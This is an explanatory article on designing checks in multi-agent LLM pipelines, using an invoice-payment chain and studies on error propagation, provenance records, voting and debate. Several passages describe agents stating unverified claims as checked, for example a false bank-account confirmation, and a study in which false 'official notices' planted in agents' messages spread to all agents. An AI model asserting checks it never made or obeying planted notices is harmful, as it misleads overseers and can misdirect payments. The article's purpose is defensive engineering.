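After a rollback, a database client can send the same commands again, but a language model may choose different ones, even from the same saved history. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) restored agents to a point just before an action they had already completed. In all ten trials, the agent repeated the action, and the outside service accepted the request as new because its details had changed. Ten trials without a restore produced no duplicates. A restored agent may also still hold a single-use approval it has already used, with no record of that use in its history.

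The log of completed actions must therefore stay outside the saved state, and the restarted agent should receive it before its first step. The program should also block any repeat of a completed action, since the model may overlook the log.

Messages to other agents are harder to undo. Suppose the vendor agent told the approval agent that a bank account matched the supplier's record, but concludes after the restart that it doesn't. The first message is still in the approval agent's history and may already have shaped its question to the manager. The orchestrator can send a correction that names the earlier message and have the approval agent redo any decision based on that message. If the supplier has already received an e-mail containing the error, the system has to send another to correct it.

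### Two bad repairs

When an approval times out, the program should keep the invoice on hold and ask someone else. Some teams may instead treat silence as consent, so that the program marks the account as approved if the manager doesn't answer within four hours. This removes the cycle, and the monitoring looks healthy because the count of finished invoices goes up. But the manager was silent because she hadn't seen the letter, and the program has now accepted the account without it. A fraudster could also exploit the rule by sending an invoice on a Friday evening.

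Restarting every agent after the same timeout is also a bad repair, because it can turn the deadlock into a livelock. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes a similar problem among robots, where resolving one deadlock causes another that leads back to the first. Restarting only one agent or adding random delays usually prevents the livelock.

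Delays don't prevent the bank account deadlock. The vendor agent asks for approval before it sends the letter, and the manager needs the letter before she approves, so the same cycle forms however long they wait. The retry has to change the order of the work, for example by attaching the letter to the first request. The orchestrator should also log which requests formed each cycle and pass the invoice to a clerk if the same cycle forms again.

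## Deciding where in the chain to check claims

A fabricated claim can make a chain pay the wrong account even if the chain never loops or deadlocks. A *hand-off check* tests a message before the next agent may use it. Each check takes time and needs something to compare the message with, so a designer has to decide which hand-offs are worth checking. The evidence favours checking a claim at the first hand-off after it appears, though less strongly than the main study of the question suggests.

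### How a wrong figure changes form

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, follow an example error through four agents that write a financial report. The researcher agent states that Boeing's cost of goods sold was $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. At this point, anyone with the company's accounts could find the error by comparing two numbers.

The analyst agent then uses the wrong figure to calculate that costs rose by 8.3% in a year. The accounts don't contain this percentage, so a checker has to work out which two figures produced it. The writer agent attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions. Finally, the reviewer agent, which has no access to the accounts, checks whether the report is consistent and approves it because it is.

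Correcting the original figure would still leave the report wrong. A rise of 8.3% to $71.2B implies that costs were about $65.7B the year before. The true figure of $63.1B would therefore mean that costs fell by 4%, so the writer agent has explained a rise that did not happen.

The reviewer's approval also makes the claim look better supported, although no agent has checked it against the accounts. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) defines this fault as a claim moving from weak to strong support by passing between components, without any new observation or valid inference.

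The vendor agent's false bank confirmation can change form in the same way. The approval agent shortens it to "vendor check passed", and the payment agent receives only the word "approved". A check on that last message would have no bank account to verify.

### How detection changes from stage to stage

Singh and Pawar built this four-agent chain with GPT-4o mini and gave it 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings with known answers. After the researcher agent finished, a program altered two or three numbers in its output for each question, 346 in total. It changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. The Boeing figure illustrates the problem, but it is only 12.8% too high, which is below the range of the injected errors.

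Two detectors then examined every agent's output. One was a model, GPT-4o, which saw no sources and judged whether each claim looked suspicious. The other was an ordinary program that compared the numbers with reference values.

| Output examined | Model judge | Number matcher | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
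| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection fell most between the researcher and the analyst, when raw figures became calculations. It hardly changed between the writer and the reviewer, because the reviewer mostly left the text alone. By the end, both detectors missed 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%).

Singh and Pawar call this loss nearly irreversible, but in their own results the matcher still found two thirds of the errors in the final report, and at least one detector found 30 errors that both detectors had missed at an earlier stage. Some of the decline may be harmless, because the percentages count all 346 errors, including any that a later agent left out of its text and that a detector therefore couldn't find.

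In a second experiment, other models judged the researcher agent's output, where the errors were still raw numbers. Llama 3 70B found 51.4% of the errors, Gemini 2.5 Flash 72.5%, DeepSeek-V3.2 75.7% and Qwen3.5 87.0%. The models could judge only whether a number was plausible. They found 71% to 98% of the altered percentages, many of which looked absurd, but only 49% to 86% of the altered dollar amounts. Singh and Pawar estimate that Qwen3.5 would find 60% to 65% of the errors in the final report, but they did not test this.

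GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini date from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, so these rates are a poor forecast for a chain built today. The choice of model can also matter a lot. *Governance at the Boundary* (2026) measured how often facts got lost between an orchestrator and its helpers in checks on customers' identities and possible money laundering. The loss rate was 56% to 85% with a 32-billion-parameter model but only 3% to 6% with GPT-4.1 mini.

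Newer models still have this problem, however. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content over 20 rounds of editing. The pattern Singh and Pawar found is more likely than their percentages to hold for newer models, because a calculated figure takes more steps to check than a raw one.

### Checking once or at every hand-off

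The third experiment compared three versions of the chain, this time using Gemini 2.5 Flash for every agent. The first version had no checks. The second ran the number matcher once, on the finished report. The third ran it at all three hand-offs, marked wrong values and added an instruction for the next agent to use the corrected ones.

| | No check | End check | Check at every hand-off |
|---|---|---|---|
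| Injected errors still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of these errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The checks at every hand-off took about 0.9 seconds in total and wrongly rejected a correct value only once in 266 interventions. But they seem to have made the reports worse to read. Singh and Pawar report a drop of 0.51 points, from 4.44 to 3.93.

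That figure is probably too high. The end check changed nothing in the reports, yet they scored 0.28 points higher than reports with no check, which suggests that scores vary by about that much from run to run. Reports checked at every hand-off scored 0.23 points lower than reports with no check. The score also measured only whether a report was consistent with itself, so a fluent report built on a false figure could score higher than an accurate one with a gap.

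However, in 87 of the 266 interventions (32.7%), the next agent dropped the wrong value without supplying the right one, and these gaps are a fault.

### Testing the formula

Singh and Pawar also give a formula for predicting how many errors get through a chain. The *escape rate* *s* of a check is the share of errors that it doesn't catch. For a line of *n* agents with a check at every hand-off, the formula is

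survival = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ₋₁.

The three checks caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors, so their escape rates were 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. The formula gives a combined escape rate of 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106, or 10.6%, but 16.2% of the errors remained in the final reports. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to reformatted, rounded or converted numbers that the matcher missed.

This comparison makes the formula look more accurate than it is. The formula predicts the share of errors that no check catches. The three checks together caught 76.9% of errors, so the measured share is 23.1%, and the formula is off by a factor of more than two. The 16.2% is lower because some uncaught errors dropped out of the text on their own.

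Multiplying the checks' escape rates fails here because it treats the checks as independent. The first check caught 261 errors and missed 85, an escape rate of 0.246. If the other two had been independent of it, they would have caught about 57% of those 85, or 48 errors. They caught five. All three checks used the same matcher, so a number in a format that the first check missed would probably get past the others too. Multiplying works only if each later rate is measured on the errors that earlier checks missed. The two later checks missed 80 of the 85, which gives 0.246 × 0.941 = 0.231, the measured value.

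Singh and Pawar take the rate of 89.3% to mean that nearly 90% of errors are beyond recovery once they are part of a narrative. The rate is also misleading because it is a share of all 346 errors, although only 85 of them were still in the text when the third check ran. (The first check also missed 85 errors, but this is a coincidence.) If the 37 errors the third check caught were all among those 85, it caught 44% of what it could have caught. By the same calculation, the second check caught 179 of 243, or 74%.

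The later checks may also have been more useful than their five new catches suggest. The first check missed only 85 of the injected errors, but the analyst agent's output after it still contained 243, so at least 158 of those had already been caught. Some may have been harmless mentions of a rejected figure. In other cases, the analyst agent probably ignored the correction, and the second check was another chance to enforce it. Singh and Pawar did not test a chain with only the first check, so it is unclear how much of the improvement that check would achieve alone.

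### Whether late checks can work

The end check could neither change the report nor send it back, so any errors it detected would have stayed in the report. The drop from 58.4% to 16.2% is therefore not evidence against late checks. The 2.3-point difference between an end check and no check is probably chance variation between runs.

The first experiment better shows what a late check can detect. The number matcher found 91.9% of the errors in the researcher agent's output and 67.1% in the final report. A fair comparison would let the end check return the report for correction, which Singh and Pawar did not try. Such a check would probably do far better than 58.4%, but each error would take more work to correct because the analyst, writer and reviewer agents would all have to run again.

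Reference values also made the checks stronger than they would be in practice. In the first experiment, the matcher had FinanceBench's correct answers, passages from the filings and the researcher agent's output from before the program altered it. A live chain has no such unaltered copy. It can compare an invoice amount with the invoice, but if a bank account is new, the company's records may contain nothing to compare it with. Without reference values, Qwen3.5 achieved the best result, 87.0%, and most of the models achieved 76% or less.

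The design also favoured early checks because every error entered the chain before the first check, which therefore had a chance to catch them all. In a real chain, later agents make errors too.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied systems that search the web and write reports with citations. They traced faulty sentences in the final report back through the agents to find where the errors began. In NVIDIA's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors arose at the last agent, the orchestrator that writes the report. In MS-Agent, the orchestrator accounted for 52.6%.

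Most of these errors were missing or incomplete citations. Only about 30% of the errors by AI-Q's orchestrator were statements unsupported by the material it had received. The method works backwards and stops at the first fault it finds, so if a sentence contains both an inherited error and a new one, it attributes the fault only to the later agent. Even so, a single check at the start of the chain would have missed many false statements.

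"Check early" therefore has to mean checking each claim the first time one agent passes it to another. In the payables chain, the program should check the amount when the intake agent passes the invoice to the vendor agent. The false bank confirmation doesn't exist until the vendor agent writes it, so the program can first catch it at the hand-off to the approval agent.

A company that can run only a few checks should put them before the steps that make claims hardest to verify, such as a calculation, a summary or a merger of several agents' findings. Theory adds little to this advice. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) shows that it is best to consider only the current step when a check has no effect on later errors or observations. That result doesn't apply to early checks, which matter because they do affect what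 happens later, and the paper's model is not evidence about real systems.

### What structured hand-offs add

Singh and Pawar's agents passed each other plain text. A *structured hand-off* puts each claim in a fixed format, often with its source, so that the next agent doesn't have to extract it from prose. Singh and Pawar name this as an untested alternative to their checks. Two studies from November 2026 test parts of it, with differing results.

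Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, passed claims through five agents. The claims came from a fact-checking dataset and were labeled "not enough info", meaning the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted them. In one version, each agent received only plain text, and in the other it also received a *provenance record* with the claim's support status, source, evidence and history. The agents ran on five small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

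When all five agents used the same model, 62.7% of the claims kept their original meaning to the end of the chain with plain text, and 97.0% did with the record. When each agent used a different model, the figures were 31.3% and 95.7%. With plain text, agents also added unsupported details.

These effects are large, but they don't show that the record made the chain more truthful. Nothing in the experiment checked or blocked unsupported claims. The benefit is that when such a claim arrives unchanged, the next reader can still see that it lacks support. Part of the effect may also come from the task. With plain text, agents wrote a summary, while with the record they filled in a form that already contained the claim, which makes copying easy. Cao and Dou did not test the parts of the record separately.

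The second study, *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), measured decisions instead of wording. In each task, an orchestrator received a business request with two mandatory requirements, such as a spending limit, and passed the requirements to two workers. A final agent combined the workers' proposals into a decision. All 48 tasks were artificial so that a program could score them exactly. The table shows the results with the small model Qwen3-8B when nobody interfered with the messages.

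| Form of hand-off | Decision broke a requirement | Decision met all requirements | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Fixed format | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0% |
| Fixed format, decision checked by a model | 18.8% | 35.4% | 45.8% |
| Exact quotes, decision checked by code | 14.6% | 43.8% | 39.6% |

In the last version, the orchestrator had to copy each requirement word for word from the request and add a rule that a program could test. The program discarded any quote that did not appear in the request. It then tested the final decision against the rules, allowed one repair, and refused to act if the repair failed. (It also signed the list of requirements to prevent tampering, which made no difference here because nobody tampered. One run in 48 failed for other reasons.)

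The format alone did little. The big improvement came from checking the decision, and even then the chain avoided bad decisions mostly by not deciding. This may be acceptable in a payables chain if the company has enough clerks to handle the invoices the chain refuses. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) also tested hand-offs and, according to Chen, Zhu and colleagues, found that a fixed format did not reliably preserve restrictions better than free text.

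The results also depended on the model. With gpt-oss-20b, decisions broke a requirement in 2.8% of runs with the plain fixed format and 11.1% with quotes and rules. With gemma-4-12b, the rates were 8.3% and 16.7%. Each rate is based on 36 runs, so the formats differ by only three runs per model, which could easily be chance. But the results give no reason to expect quotes and rules to help a model that already makes few mistakes.

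When the researchers gave Qwen3-8B's chain a correct list of requirements, no decision broke any of them. All the remaining violations therefore came from the step where the orchestrator read the request and wrote the list. This supports checking at the first hand-off, as Singh and Pawar's work does, but on different grounds. If the list is wrong, every later check uses the wrong rules.

### What to record about each claim

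A provenance record states where a claim came from, who checked it and against what. Standard interfaces between agents tend to lose this information. According to *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026), they pass on a decision but discard the uncertainty behind it. For a payment, the most useful distinction is between quoted, inferred and unverified claims.

| Status | When the program assigns it | What the next agent may do |
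|---|---|---|
| Quoted | The exact words or number appear in the named source | Treat it as what the source says |
| Inferred | The record lists the claims behind it, and the program can repeat the calculation | Use it as long as those claims stand |
| Unverified | Neither of the above | Request a check, but not act on it |

A claim marked "quoted" can still be false. An exact quotation of the bank account number on a forged invoice shows only that the invoice contains that number. The record therefore needs a separate entry for checks against another source, such as the supplier's record. An inferred claim can't have a better status than the weakest claim it depends on. If the amount on an invoice is unverified, so is any total that includes it.

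The record for the false bank confirmation might look like this:

```
claim:            supplier 114 has confirmed the new account
made by:          vendor agent, 14 March, 09:12
status:           unverified
source:           none
checked against:  nothing
used in:          approval question 7
```

The time is there because a claim can go out of date, for example if a clerk changes the supplier's record an hour later. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) likewise recommends that a hand-over record show when a fact applies and keep conflicts visible. If the invoice and the supplier's record differ, the program should pass on both values with their sources, so that no agent quietly picks one.

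The program should keep the record and set each claim's status, because models do neither reliably. When Mistral 7B was the fourth agent in Cao and Dou's mixed chain, it returned a complete record in only 64.6% of cases. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, found that summaries and memory notes often drop the mark "unverified" while keeping the claim, and recommends storing the status as structured data attached to the claim. A new claim should start as unverified and change status only when the program records a source or a check. An agent's statement that it has verified something isn't enough. Cao and Dou's instructions asked every agent for a "verified summary", although the experiment included no verification step.

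The wording of a claim also matters, because the next agent reads it as text. In *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), agents acted on a plain assertion 85% of the time and on a properly tentative statement less than 25% of the time. When a claim carried a label such as "reportedly", they acted on it 43% to 57% of the time on average, and the same label could have opposite effects on two models. For an unverified claim, "We do not yet know whether this account belongs to the supplier" is therefore better than "The supplier has reportedly confirmed the account", because it puts the doubt in the statement itself.

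### Placing the checks in the payables chain

The first check belongs between the intake agent and the vendor agent. The intake agent has to return the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account, together with the exact text it took them from. An ordinary program looks for that text in the invoice and compares the values with it. If "€1,250.00" has become 12,500, the program catches the error before any agent calculates with it. Before comparing amounts, the program should convert them to one currency unit and number format, since mismatched formats kept some of Singh and Pawar's checks from working.

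The second check comes when the vendor agent passes its findings to the approval agent. Each finding must include a source that the program can open, such as an entry in the supplier's record or a letter on file. The false bank confirmation includes no source, so it stays unverified, and the approval agent has to ask for evidence or send the invoice to a clerk. Designers must decide separately whether a program, another agent or a person should judge less clear-cut evidence.

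Later agents should also be able to open the sources themselves. Hirsch and colleagues found that short extracts from a single document were AI-Q's most reliable material, with errors in 3.8% of cases, while 70.8% of the sentences they sampled from its research notes contained an error. When they gave the orchestrator extracts instead of notes, the share of statements that the cited sources supported rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. This gain could be chance, since the test used 50 questions and each figure has a standard error of about four points, but the change did not noticeably lower the quality of the reports. In the payables chain, the approval agent would receive the relevant lines of the invoice and the supplier's record along with the vendor agent's summary.

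When a check finds an error, the program should replace the wrong value with the right one and use the record to find every claim that depends on that value. Just noting that the value is wrong isn't enough, as the 87 gaps in Singh and Pawar's reports show. The program can recalculate totals and percentages itself, which is safer than asking a model. In *Think Fast, Talk Smart* (2026), a system that writes short health reports made numerical errors in 0.7% of cases when ordinary code did the comparisons and in 16.9% when a model did them.

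Sentences based on the wrong value should be rewritten, and the next check should confirm that the new draft contains the right value and not the wrong one. If nobody knows the right value, the message should include that fact, and the invoice should be held. In the Boeing example, the program would change $71.2B to $63.1B and the 8.3% rise to a 4% fall, then return the sentence about supply chain disruptions to the writer agent, because an explanation can't be corrected by calculation.

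## Choosing what does the checking: another agent, a vote or the source

After deciding where to check a claim, a designer has to choose what checks it. Another agent is the easiest choice, because the chain already runs several and a reviewer needs little more than a new prompt. But studies disagree on whether adding agents corrects errors or reinforces them.

### Evidence that later agents correct errors

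Jamshidi and colleagues had chains of agents write on ten general-knowledge topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three. Each agent received the original prompt and everything the earlier agents had written, then produced its own version. They scored each answer by splitting it into individual claims, comparing these with reference facts and combining the result with a language model's judgement. Scores run from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more unsupported content.

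In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. The researchers also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. In 54.6% of the cases they classified, the next agent corrected a false claim or brought it closer to the facts. The false claim remained in 21.3% of cases and got worse in 7.3%.

These results are the strongest argument for adding agents, but factual accuracy slipped from 0.789 to 0.769 over the same three agents. In 11.4% of cases the next agent deleted the claim, and in 3.8% it corrupted or removed a correct one. Part of the improvement may therefore come from answers that make fewer claims.

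The fall may also come from a change of model. The averages show that GPT-5.3 was the first agent, DeepSeek-V3 the second and LLaMA-3-70B the third in all 500 runs. GPT-5.3's overall score (0.417564) is exactly the mean of the first agents' scores in the two chain lengths (0.412643 and 0.422485), and LLaMA's overall score matches the last agent's score in the three-agent chains to six decimal places. If LLaMA generally makes fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.3, the score would fall even if no agent corrected anything.

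A further test varied the order of the models. GPT-5.3 scored 0.417 when it worked alone and 0.326 or 0.338 when it went last, depending on the order of the other two. It wrote the final answer in both cases, so reading the other drafts seems to have helped. This fall is a little over half the size of the original one. But GPT-5.3 may have copied better drafts without finding any errors in them. When a model revised its own answer, the score fell only from 0.418 to 0.371.

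Giving a single agent retrieved documents improved both its score for unsupported content and its factual accuracy. The paper gives two sets of figures for this method, with unsupported-content scores of 0.333 and 0.352 and accuracies of 0.798 and 0.815. A single agent without documents had an accuracy of 0.792. The three-agent chain had the lowest unsupported-content score but was also the least accurate.

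Jamshidi and colleagues also planned to test chains of five and seven agents and chains with planted errors, but they report no results for either. Their study therefore doesn't show whether the improvement continues in longer chains, or what happens to a false claim once an agent has presented it as fact.

### Evidence that agents entrench errors

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a false claim in six agent frameworks to see how it spread. LangChain and MetaGPT ran the agents in a line, AutoGen and CAMEL let all agents read each other's messages, and LangGraph and CrewAI used a central manager with workers. The claim, which the researchers put in the first agent's instructions, was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They then counted the agents that repeated the notice or relied on it, leaving out any that explicitly rejected it.

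In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the claim by the end, even though some of these systems included a reviewer or a quality-assurance agent. In the two frameworks with a manager, a claim that started with the manager reached all the agents, while one that started with a worker reached only 9.7% of them in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI.

The researchers model the spread like a contagion. If one message persuades an agent with probability *β*, and *k* other agents repeat the claim, the agent adopts it with probability

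1 − (1 − *β*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

For agents that all read each other's messages, the best fit was *β* = 0.37, meaning that one message would persuade an agent 37% of the time. Four agents making the same claim would persuade it 1 − 0.63⁴ = 84% of the time, but the fourth message adds no evidence if all four got the claim from the same source. Agents rarely dropped a claim after adopting it, with an estimated rate of at most 2.5% per round.

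Xie and colleagues derive a warning sign from this model. A claim should spread at first if *βρ* is greater than the rate at which agents drop it, where *ρ* measures how strongly the agents' messages feed back on each other. For five agents that all read each other, *ρ* is 4, so *βρ* is 1.48, far above the drop rate of 0.025. In a straight line of agents where no messages go back, *ρ* is zero, but a claim can still travel from one end to the other. So a low value doesn't prove that a chain is safe, and the researchers call the measure a heuristic.

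The first experiment was a hard test for the agents because the claim was in an agent's own instructions. In a second experiment, the researchers inserted false claims as ordinary messages. Plainly stated claims almost always failed, but succeeded in 46.7% of runs in one combination of framework and task. The same kind of claim, presented as an official notice, succeeded in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and in 32% to 52% in CrewAI.

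So agents do reject some false claims, but a claim's appearance strongly affects whether they do. The vendor agent's false bank confirmation would be hard to reject because it looks like the result of a check that agent was supposed to carry out.

### A remedy that compares claims with a record

Xie and colleagues' remedy is a program that sits between the agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. It passes on claims that follow from the record and returns claims that contradict it to the sender, along with the conflicting evidence. It either labels the rest as uncertain or uses a model to help check them against a knowledge base. It also limits how many times an agent can resubmit a message, so the corrections can't become an endless loop.

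The researchers tested three versions of this program and compared them with agents that reviewed their own messages before sending them. The table averages the results over three frameworks and over plain and official-looking claims.

| Method | Runs with a usable result free of the false claim | Tokens per such result | Seconds per such result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own messages | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
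| Claim record, uncertain claims labelled | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim record, uncertain claims from central agents checked | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim record, all uncertain claims checked | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

Most of self-review's 32% came from the plainly stated claims. Against official-looking ones, it produced a good result in only 0.8% to 19.2% of runs. At the other end of the table, checking every uncertain claim scored two percentage points higher than checking only those from central agents, but used almost twice as many tokens.

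Detecting a false claim helped very little unless the program also blocked it. With detection on but blocking removed, only 3.1% of the final results were free of the false claim, compared with 2.2% with no protection. Detection alone also used nearly five times as many tokens as no protection.

The researchers built the knowledge base themselves, so it may have answered more questions than a company's records would. The labelling version's success is more encouraging because that version doesn't look up uncertain claims. It was less reliable in LangGraph, where it produced a good result in 58.3% of runs with one kind of official-looking claim.

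### How agreement replaces evidence

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two ways agents can reach a false consensus, both of which can affect a reviewer agent. Agents that share a model may make the same error independently, or agents with different answers may drift towards what seems to be the majority view.

*Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example of this drift, in which seven agents discuss whether spiders approach people and initially split four to three. Over the next rounds, a weak explanation about spiders seeking cover gains credibility through repetition, and the group settles on the wrong answer. One agent starts with the right answer at a confidence of 0.63 and ends with the wrong one at 0.80. Reid and colleagues describe the same effect and point out that a consensus can strengthen at each step even though no agent was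 confident at the start.

Debate helps agents keep a right answer that most of them already hold, but it does much less for a group that starts out wrong. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that began in a correct majority kept the right answer more than 97% of the time, while debates that overturned an incorrect majority were relatively rare.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classified faults in the logs of such systems. Of 2,677 logs with a faulty group decision, 1,913 (71%) contained a premature consensus. In 1,053 of those, agents agreed because others did or treated the agreement itself as evidence. Because these figures cover only logs with faulty decisions, they don't measure how often group decisions fail.

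A designer can reduce the drift by having the program give the reviewer the claim and the source first, store its verdict, and only then show it what other agents concluded. If the approval agent reads "vendor check passed" before it opens the supplier's letter, its verdict is partly a response to the vendor agent's verdict.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between the two main studies probably comes from whether the agents' training covered the facts they were checking. Training data includes many accounts of photosynthesis, so an agent can recognise a false statement about it without opening a document. It can't show whether a data source moved last week or whether supplier 114 has a new bank account. A reviewer can judge such a claim only by its plausibility, so it can miss a false claim that is well made.

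General knowledge is not fully reliable either. Jamshidi and colleagues measured an average score of 0.265 for photosynthesis but 0.487 for black holes. A reviewer may therefore be much less useful on one well-known topic than on another.

Access to the original task and sources matters for the same reason. Each of Jamshidi and colleagues' agents saw the original prompt, so it could start again from the question. The reviewer agent in the Boeing example had only the report. The approval agent can check the vendor agent's summary against the supplier's letter only if it receives the letter. Otherwise, it can check little more than the summary's grammar and logic.

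The studies also differ in which models worked together. Jamshidi and colleagues used three models from three developers, and their chains improved more than a model that revised its own work. This suggests that a reviewer should run on a different model from the agent it checks, although different models often make the same mistakes.

### When two checkers miss the same errors

Suppose two checkers each miss 25% of false claims, and the program stops a claim if either checker objects. If their misses are independent, 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of false claims get past both. If they always miss the same claims, 25% still get through, as with one checker.

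Most pairs of checkers fall somewhere in between. If each misses a share *p* and the correlation between their misses is *φ*, the share that both miss is

*p*² + *φp*(1 − *p*).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine models. At that correlation, two checkers that each miss 25% of false claims would together miss 0.0625 + 0.391 × 0.1875 = 13.6%. If the chain produced 400 false claims a year, 25 would get past two checkers with independent errors, 54 past two with the average correlation and 100 past two with identical errors.

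Kohli's models came from seven families and classified how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. To express how much independent information a panel of *k* judges provides, Kohli uses a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 provide 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding judges hardly helps, because even an unlimited number with the same correlation would provide only 1 / 0.391 = 2.6 effective votes. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

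Choosing models from different companies made little difference. Judges from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different families. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Correlations for single pairs ranged from 0.161 to 0.603, with the highest for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two checkers that each miss 25% of errors would jointly miss 9.3% at the lowest correlation and 17.6% at the highest, so a company should measure the overlap on its own documents rather than infer it from who developed the models.

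Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. That ambiguity doesn't explain the result, because nine judges still provided only 1.99 effective votes on a different test, in which they chose the better of two responses and the answers were fixed in advance. Both tests rely on a model's own judgement. Models that compare a claim with a document may make less similar errors, but Kohli did not test this.

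*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also found large overlaps in the errors of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. A better second model will therefore catch more errors overall, but the ones it misses are more likely to be ones the first model also missed.

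In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

When a reviewer makes errors similar to those of the agent it checks, those errors also distort its reports. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer. If the vendor agent and its reviewer miss the same errors, the reviewer's high approval rate will look like evidence that the vendor agent works well. Reid and colleagues give the example of fraud checks in which every agent agrees that a transaction is legitimate, until human auditors find the pattern that all the agents missed.

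### Voting and debate as checks

Voting can remove random errors. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, ran five copies of the same small model on seven question sets. Voting raised average accuracy from 72.1% to 76.9% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 62.0% to 72.4% with Llama 3.1-8B.

The gains from voting depended on the kind of error. On arithmetic, a vote among copies of Qwen raised accuracy from 81.4% to 99.0%. The copies evidently made different slips, so the right answer usually won. On questions in professional medicine, accuracy rose only from 78.7% to 79.4%, probably because the copies had the same gaps in knowledge. Llama gained more in medicine, from 74.4% to 82.0%, but only about half as much as in arithmetic.

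The overlap that Kohli measured also weakens votes among different models. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models gave the right answer. Their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

A majority vote is also the wrong rule for stopping dangerous claims. If three independent checkers each miss 25% of false claims, a majority vote lets through the 15.6% that at least two of them miss. If a single objection is enough to stop a claim, only the 1.6% that all three miss get through.

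This stricter rule causes more false alarms. If each checker wrongly objects to 5% of good claims, three independent checkers would together stop 14.3% of them. Disagreement can also be too common to be a useful warning. Kohli's judges disagreed on 68% of items, and sending all of those to a clerk would defeat the purpose of automation.

In a *debate*, agents read each other's answers and may change their own before the vote. Choi and colleagues tested nine versions of debate. The best averaged 73.8% accuracy with Qwen and 69.9% with Llama, both lower than the accuracy of a vote without discussion. Several versions did worse than a single agent. These models were small, but voting also accounted for most of the gain in a test with the larger Qwen2.5-32B.

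Their theory explains why debate may add nothing on average. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 6 to the right answer and 4 to a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 60%. It then reads the answer of another agent with the same belief and adds 1 to the weight of whatever that agent chose. With a probability of 0.6 its belief rises to 7/11, and with a probability of 0.4 it falls to 6/11. The average is

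0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6,

the same as before. Individual debates can go either way, but the expected belief in the right answer doesn't change.

This result assumes that agents count answers without weighing the reasons for them. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts it with a 2025 theory by Hu and colleagues, in which debate can beat a vote if at least one response strongly fits the correct solution. The two theories are compatible if debate helps only when agents can recognise a good answer. An agent can demonstrate an arithmetic error by working through the sum, which the others can repeat, but agents cannot establish who owns a bank account by arguing unless one of them has evidence.

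### Comparing the kinds of checker

The table compares ways to check a single claim. It assumes that the model-based checkers receive no source beyond the message, as in many chains.

| Checker | Can catch | Likely to miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model with a reviewer's prompt | Slips and contradictions within the message | Errors the model tends to repeat, and facts found only in company records | One model call |
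| Different model | Some errors peculiar to the first model | Errors common to many models, and facts found only in company records | One model call and perhaps a second supplier |
| Vote of five | Random slips in reading or calculation | Errors that most of the voters share | Five model calls |
| Debate of five, two rounds | Errors that one agent can demonstrate to the others | Popular or persuasive errors | Fifteen model calls, the later ones with longer inputs |
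| Program that matches the claim with a record | Wrong amounts, names and account numbers | Errors in the record, claims with no record, and changes of meaning | Very little per check, but someone must maintain the record |
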